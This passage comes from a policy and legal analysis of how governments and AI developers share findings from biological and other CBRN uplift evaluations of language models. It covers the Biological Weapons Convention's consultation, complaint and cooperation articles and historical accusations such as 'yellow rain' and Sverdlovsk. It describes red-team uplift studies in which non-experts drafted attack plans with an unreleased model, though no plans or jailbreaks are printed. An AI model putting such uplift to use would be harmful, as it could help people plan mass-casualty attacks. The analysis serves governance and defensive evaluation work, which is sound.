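Another way to limit the content is to share conclusions but keep the underlying record private. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026). They had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only public tools such as internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had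 involved the model.

The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. Only radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans did not, although experts rated the instruction in 19 percent of the model-assisted ones as equal to an expert's or better. The team published its criteria and its results for each type of weapon but not the plans.

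A weapons program learns very little from such a report. But an allied government can't check the biological result by regrading the plans, so it has to trust experts the company chose. The published summary also has too little detail for an engineer trying to repair a safeguard. The company still holds hundreds of attack plans, so it needs the same limits on access as an institute with a file of transcripts.

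### The NTI working group

A new group has chosen to discuss only what is already public, the strictest limit on content. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes this forum, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) announced in August 2026. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and receives technical advice from SecureBio, a US biosecurity nonprofit. Members come from organizations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or conduct biological tests of AI models.

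The group wants to find out when results from different organizations are comparable. A model can score differently when testers set its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", for example, and reports do not always give the setting. The group plans a shared research agenda, a classification of test types and a standard form for reporting results. It also plans an exercise in which members decide how they would respond to the same published or hypothetical finding. It will not test or certify models or decide whether a company should release one.

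Its information rules are simple. Everything members present must already be lawfully public, and any analysis of test methods must stay general. Members must not share:

- exact prompts, jailbreaks or weaknesses of particular models
- unpublished technical material or details of how a test works
- laboratory protocols or troubleshooting advice
- anything else that could materially increase the risk of biological or cyber misuse

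Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. NTI says the rule covers attribution only and does not allow anyone to disclose restricted information. The organizers check the group's written work against these limits before circulating it.

These are the strongest content rules of any arrangement described here. They suit a group that includes both Chinese and American organizations, whose governments might object to a more detailed exchange. Because members discuss only public information, they should rarely need an export license, and the unpublished membership list matters less than it would in a secret exchange. A discussion of which abilities remove a real obstacle to an attacker could still help someone set priorities, even if it contains no instructions.

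The drawback is that the group cannot examine the findings that matter most, such as the UK institute's unpublished biology results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also cannot examine the test questions a partner would need to reproduce a private score. Where published evidence doesn't support a comparison, the group will say so and identify the further study needed. Its reporting form may achieve more in the long run, because testers who publish their settings and scoring rules let others check more of the work without seeing a dangerous answer.

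Other arrangements allow more sensitive exchanges among narrower groups. Australia Group governments meet in private to share intelligence on illicit buyers and proliferation trends, and they have a permanent group of technical experts on new technologies. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement among its member companies to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Neither publishes what its members tell one another. The Australia Group could be useful for sharing general warnings about a model, but it has far too many members for sharing a detailed transcript.

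### Showing that the purpose was protective

Purpose is the hardest thing to prove, because a defender and an attacker can read the same document. Before sharing a finding, a sender can strengthen its case by recording what defensive question the recipient needs to answer and why less detail would not be enough. This record takes little effort and is weak evidence on its own, since a dishonest sender could write one too, but writing it requires an honest sender to ask about the recipient's plans.

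A recipient's later actions are better evidence of its purpose. When Amazon's test showed radiological uplift, the company retrained the model and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds when they retested it before wider release. A developer can give an institute that kind of record after each repair. An allied ministry can similarly report which detector or stockpile it changed because of a finding. A government that can show no defensive result several years after receiving transcripts would have a harder time explaining why it needed them.

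A government could support this evidence by mentioning its AI testing and main exchange partners in the annual biodefense declarations it already files, without describing any results. Hostile governments can use a declaration to decide where to direct their spies, so it would be safer to name the program and its purpose than the laboratories that keep the transcripts.

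## What can other states do if they object?

A state that suspects two allies of exchanging weapons know-how can ask them to explain, call a meeting of the Convention's parties or complain to the UN Security Council. These steps are unlikely to produce a ruling against Britain or the United States, because the meetings work by consensus and both countries have a veto in the Council. An accusation can still do harm, and governments that keep their exchanges secret would find it hard to rebut one. Many developing countries object instead that small groups of rich states keep useful biology to themselves.

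### From a question to a complaint

An objecting government can first write privately to the British government under Article V and ask what the UK institute sends to the US government, and why. Britain has promised to consult and cooperate, but the article sets no deadline and does not specify what a state must disclose.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can request a formal consultative meeting under a procedure that the 1986 and 1991 Review Conferences worked out. The request goes to the treaty's depositaries, Britain, Russia and the United States. Any party may attend and bring experts. The meeting can hear evidence and question the accused state, but it can't order an inspection, and in practice it reaches a conclusion only if everyone agrees, including the accused.

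Under Article VI, a party can lodge a complaint with the Security Council, which should include "all possible evidence" that it is valid. The Council decides whether to investigate. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each block an inquiry into themselves or an ally. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but Council members rarely insist on it.

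A state that objects to a secret exchange of AI findings would find the demand for evidence especially hard to meet, because it would usually need a leak or a spy to show what the findings contained.

Other routes are even more limited. The Convention does not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about it. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but sending a transcript does not count as using one.

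### The Southeast Asia accusation

In 1982 two US secretaries of state, Alexander Haig and then George Shultz, published reports accusing the Soviet Union of helping to wage toxin warfare in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The United States alleged that the Soviet Union had produced, transferred and used trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons that certain molds make. The affair became known as "yellow rain" because witnesses described a yellow substance falling from the sky. It is the best-known accusation that a state breached Article III by transferring toxin weapons to its allies.

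The United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly, in which no state has a veto, had already asked the Secretary-General in December 1980 to investigate reports of chemical attacks. His experts interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan but could not enter the areas where the attacks had allegedly taken place. In 1982 they reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them.

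Scientists then undermined this evidence. Meselson, the Harvard biologist, summarized their work in a 1991 newsletter of the UN's disarmament research institute, which opens with de Jonge Oudraat's *Note from the Editor* (1991). Laboratories of the US Army and the British and Swedish defense ministries analyzed samples from the alleged attacks and could not confirm the first reports of toxins. Under the microscope, the yellow material contained large amounts of pollen, and every properly examined sample looked like honey bee droppings, which sometimes fall in showers during mass flights. A US team based in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 also came to doubt the witnesses.

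Meselson was not neutral, since he was a leading critic of the accusation. But the laboratory tests that failed to confirm it came largely from governments with no wish to clear the Soviet Union. The US government did not change its position, and in February 1991 President George H. W. Bush was still reporting the violation to Congress.

The same report accused the Soviet Union of causing a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which killed 64 people by the Soviet doctors' count. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and did not let outsiders visit. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. The United States was therefore right about Sverdlovsk but had poor evidence for its other accusation, and for more than a decade other governments had no agreed way to tell which accusation was correct.

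### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In 2022 Russia became the first party to use Article VI, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were violating Article I. It had earlier made similar claims about a laboratory in Georgia. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did ordinary public health work and that both governments had publicly documented the program for years.

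Russia began with Article V. The parties had held only one formal consultative meeting before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. That meeting ended without a finding. The new one opened with a short procedural session in August 2022 and continued in September. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), the key sentence of the meeting's report was "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting". Several governments, including Australia, Canada and Norway, had defended the laboratories as a model of the peaceful cooperation that Article X promises.

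Russia then complained to the Security Council and proposed a commission of all 15 members to investigate. On 2 November 2022 China and Russia voted for the draft resolution, France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The draft received two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

At the Ninth Review Conference, a few weeks after the vote, many delegations called Russia's claims groundless, and Russia answered that only Western states were doing so. It interrupted Ukraine's statement four times with points of order. Russia repeated the claims in the closing session, where speakers normally only thank the organizers, and the American delegation walked out, according to *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*, a December 2022 report in the Austrian newspaper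 Tiroler Tageszeitung. Russia also proposed that states declare the military-funded laboratories they support abroad, and was still pressing for this in August 2026.

### What the complaint suggests for secret exchanges

Russia's complaint failed largely because the evidence was weak. CBW Events reports that experts around the world saw nothing in the published material inconsistent with peaceful research. That judgment would be harder to make if Russia accused the UK and US institutes of passing each other weapons instructions, because outsiders could read the 2024 agreement and the joint reports but not the UK's unpublished biology results.

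Britain would struggle to rebut the charge by publishing those results, because the most detailed ones may be too dangerous to release. It could use records and fixes from developers and ministries to show that its purpose was protective, but skeptics would have to take the content of the findings on trust. An accusation can survive in those conditions. In the yellow rain affair, the United States repeated its accusation for years after its own laboratories had failed to support it.

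Secrecy also protects the allies, because a rival cannot complain about an exchange it does not know about. If it knows only that the exchange exists, it will struggle to provide the evidence Article VI requires. But the Security Council's votes in 2022 show that a complaint with little evidence can still occupy the Council and a Review Conference for months, so the evidence requirement does little to deter a government that mainly wants publicity.

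In his 1991 article, Meselson argued that having scientists from other countries work inside a biodefense laboratory could give stronger assurance than a formal inspection. Under his proposal, visitors could enter any part of a declared site and ask about safety and the general nature of the work, except for a few sensitive subjects such as contingency plans. This approach suits AI testing fairly well. The UK institute could let scientists from countries outside the exchange watch how it designs a test, grades answers and decides who may read a result, without showing them the dangerous answers. Such a visit would give Britain foreign witnesses who were not its allies, though it could not prove that nothing improper happens elsewhere.

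### Control or cooperation

The parties' longest-running dispute is over refusals to share. Article X commits states to the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes and requires them to implement the Convention without hampering economic or technological development.

Article X attracted little controversy when it was negotiated, and served partly to induce countries that had never considered biological weapons to join. Over the following decades, developing countries came to read it as a duty to actively help them. They objected that the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, discriminates against countries outside it. During the protocol negotiations of the 1990s, some governments wanted to abolish all restrictions on transfers between parties, and others wanted an international body to rule on refusals. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela now lead the complaint, arguing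 that sanctions, embargoes and license refusals, especially American ones, keep out medical and biological supplies in breach of Article X.

Supplier states answer that Article III binds each of them individually. If a committee could overrule a refusal, a government might have to send equipment to a buyer it believed was making weapons, and would still be responsible for the breach. They add that they refuse few requests and fund a great deal of cooperation.

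Both sides can cite the Review Conferences. Six of them warned against using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, and three of those six also called for export controls, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The underlying dispute is over who judges the purpose of a transfer when the buyer and the seller disagree, which these statements don't resolve.

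The argument was still going on in August 2026, when India and Norway tried to find a compromise. According to an automatic transcript of the 20 August exchange (United Nations, 2026), Australia wanted the text to mention "challenges" to cooperation, while Cuba and Belarus insisted on "obstacles". Cuba also asked the drafters to replace "purposes not prohibited" with "peaceful purposes". The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, at first resisted, saying "Maybe what's peaceful for me is not peaceful for you", but then accepted the change.

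The American delegation proposed a new paragraph at that session encouraging parties to note that national controls on the transfer of equipment, materials and "scientific and technical information" are important for preventing the spread of biological weapons. China and Iran responded by asking that a neighboring paragraph require national rules on transfers to be consistent with Article X in particular. France and Germany thought this unnecessary because Article X is already part of the Convention.

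The American wording matters for the meaning of "transfer" in Article III, because a state that lists information among the things whose transfer it controls cannot easily insist that only physical things can be transferred. However, the proposal was about national measures and came up in a part of the text on cooperation, so even if the parties accepted it, it would only weakly support reading the transfer clause to cover knowledge. CBW Events reports that the next day the parties agreed on a revised paragraph on restrictions, which recalls what earlier Review Conferences had said, but left one of its sub-paragraphs open.

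### Do shared findings invite the same complaint?

No developing country appears to have complained yet that it cannot see AI uplift findings, but one easily could. The findings are scientific information shared among a few rich allies, and people in Nairobi or Jakarta can use the same chatbots as people in London. If a test showed that a popular model made a dangerous procedure much easier, a health ministry in any of these cities would want to know. A country could also cite Article X, which commits parties that are able to do so to cooperate in applying biological discoveries to disease prevention.

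The allies have a good answer to part of this. A transcript that explains how to overcome a production problem contains little that a health ministry needs, and sending it to many governments would make it more likely that one of them misuses it or has it stolen. Refusing to send it would be consistent with the parties' own call to check the intended use. The allies could add that a finding about a chatbot's weaknesses, unlike a vaccine process or a fermenter, is not a technology that anyone needs for development.

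That answer does not work for less detailed findings. A statement that a model performs worse than experts, or a table of scores on harmless laboratory questions, carries almost no risk. Because the UK institute published none of its biology findings from the joint tests, a critic could fairly ask whether it had separated the dangerous parts from the rest. An ally that gives its partners a general warning about a model, but does not warn other parties to the Convention whose citizens face the same risk, would be in a weak position under Article X, even though the article sets no precise duty to share such warnings.

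Critics may object both that the exchange spreads weapons knowledge and that it unfairly excludes them, but it is hard to make both complaints about the same document. Giving 189 governments a transcript that would help a weapons program would be worse than giving it to two, while sharing a finding with an ally does not violate Article III if the finding is harmless enough for everyone to have. The allies could meet most of both complaints by offering general results to any party that asks and giving detailed records only to recipients with a demonstrated need.

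### The Working Group and AI

The Working Group that the Ninth Review Conference created in 2022 might take up such questions. It covers seven topics, including cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, and compliance and verification, and it decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes concerns that the consensus rule gives every state a veto in practice, and observes that a few delegations are holding up a package that most others support. CBW Events' August report names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has also objected to particular points, including the words "legally binding".

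The need for consensus has already made the group miss one opportunity. In 2024 many governments wanted a Special Conference the next year to create two bodies, one to promote cooperation and one to review science. Russia halted the plan near the end of the December session by invoking its own interpretation of the group's mandate, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

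The group has said little about AI so far. At the opening of the August 2026 session, Meyer cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He warned that these abilities could outpace governments' capacity to understand and control them. The measures on science in the October 2025 draft do not mention AI by name. They encourage parties to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and to take national measures against their misuse, but do not cover how governments should test AI models or share the results.

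The draft's main proposal on compliance is another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures. The group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate alleged breaches quickly. Under the 2025 text, it would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov quickly welcomed the idea. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the parties to use the political opening instead of picking over the details.

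Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the plan in Geneva on 15 December 2025, but gave few details. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Zanders, a longtime observer of these meetings, found the presentation mostly elementary. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he notes that DiNanno mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI, and that Washington submitted no working paper on the proposal. Such tools would in any case do little about a private exchange between two governments, because software that analyzes declarations and shipments would not detect an email from one institute to another.

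DiNanno spoke on the only day of the latest annual meeting of the parties. The meeting was supposed to last three days, but Russia raised the same procedural objections that had disrupted the two previous years. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the 119 delegations present could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure. About a dozen spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Governments submitted their planned speeches in writing.

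### Could the Tenth Review Conference adopt an understanding?

The 2026 annual meeting, planned for 14–16 December, is supposed to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which is due in 2027. That conference could agree on how the convention's existing words apply to AI testing, as the 1996 conference did for the use of biological weapons. A useful understanding could briefly state that testing AI models for biological risk is a protective purpose, that parties may share the results with recipients whose purpose they have checked, and that they should restrict access to detailed records.

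The conference could approach the subject in at least four ways:

| Route | What it could achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence on Article III in the final declaration | An agreed reading of how the article applies to AI findings | The 2022 conference could not agree on its article-by-article review |
| A new question in the annual reports | Regular disclosure of who tests models and with which partners | Filing is voluntary in practice, and Russia wants its own question on military laboratories abroad |
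| A temporary group under the new science body | Expert advice on which kinds of finding are dangerous | The body does not exist yet, and its advice would not interpret the treaty |
| A joint statement by the countries that share findings | A public record of the practice and its legal basis | It would bind nobody else |

The annual reports look the most practical. The 2025 draft includes a review of these reports, starting at the Tenth Review Conference, where parties could propose new questions. In August 2026 delegations provisionally agreed on the whole section on confidence-building, but any state can reopen agreed text until it has accepted the entire package. A question about AI testing would give objecting governments something to discuss under Article V without requiring anyone to reveal a result.

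An agreed sentence on Article III is much less likely. No draft text exists, and the Working Group has spent its time on matters that delegations have debated for decades. Russia would have little reason to endorse an exchange between Britain and the United States. Developing countries would probably ask for access to findings in return, and the American government might resist any wording that seemed to regulate its own testing. The conference is more likely to note in general terms that AI brings both risks and benefits, which would leave the meaning of the assistance clause unchanged.

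The allies could issue a joint statement without anyone else's consent. Once they had described what they share and why they think Article III allows it, other parties' silence would begin to count as some evidence of acceptance, which would strengthen the allies' legal argument over time. The risk is that Russia or another party would formally object, and the allies could then no longer suggest that nobody disagreed.

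All of this depends on the Working Group's final session in December. The agreed share of its draft rose from about 60 percent in February 2026 to more than 90 percent in August, but the unsettled parts include the most political ones. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, would be better. The Protocol does not cover assistance or transfers, so a move there would leave those issues without an active forum.

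Other talks in Geneva give little reason to expect quick action. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Meyer said there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). If the biological weapons conference does not deal with AI testing in 2027, the next regular conference is five years later. Delegations still disagree about whether the annual meetings held in between may make substantive decisions.
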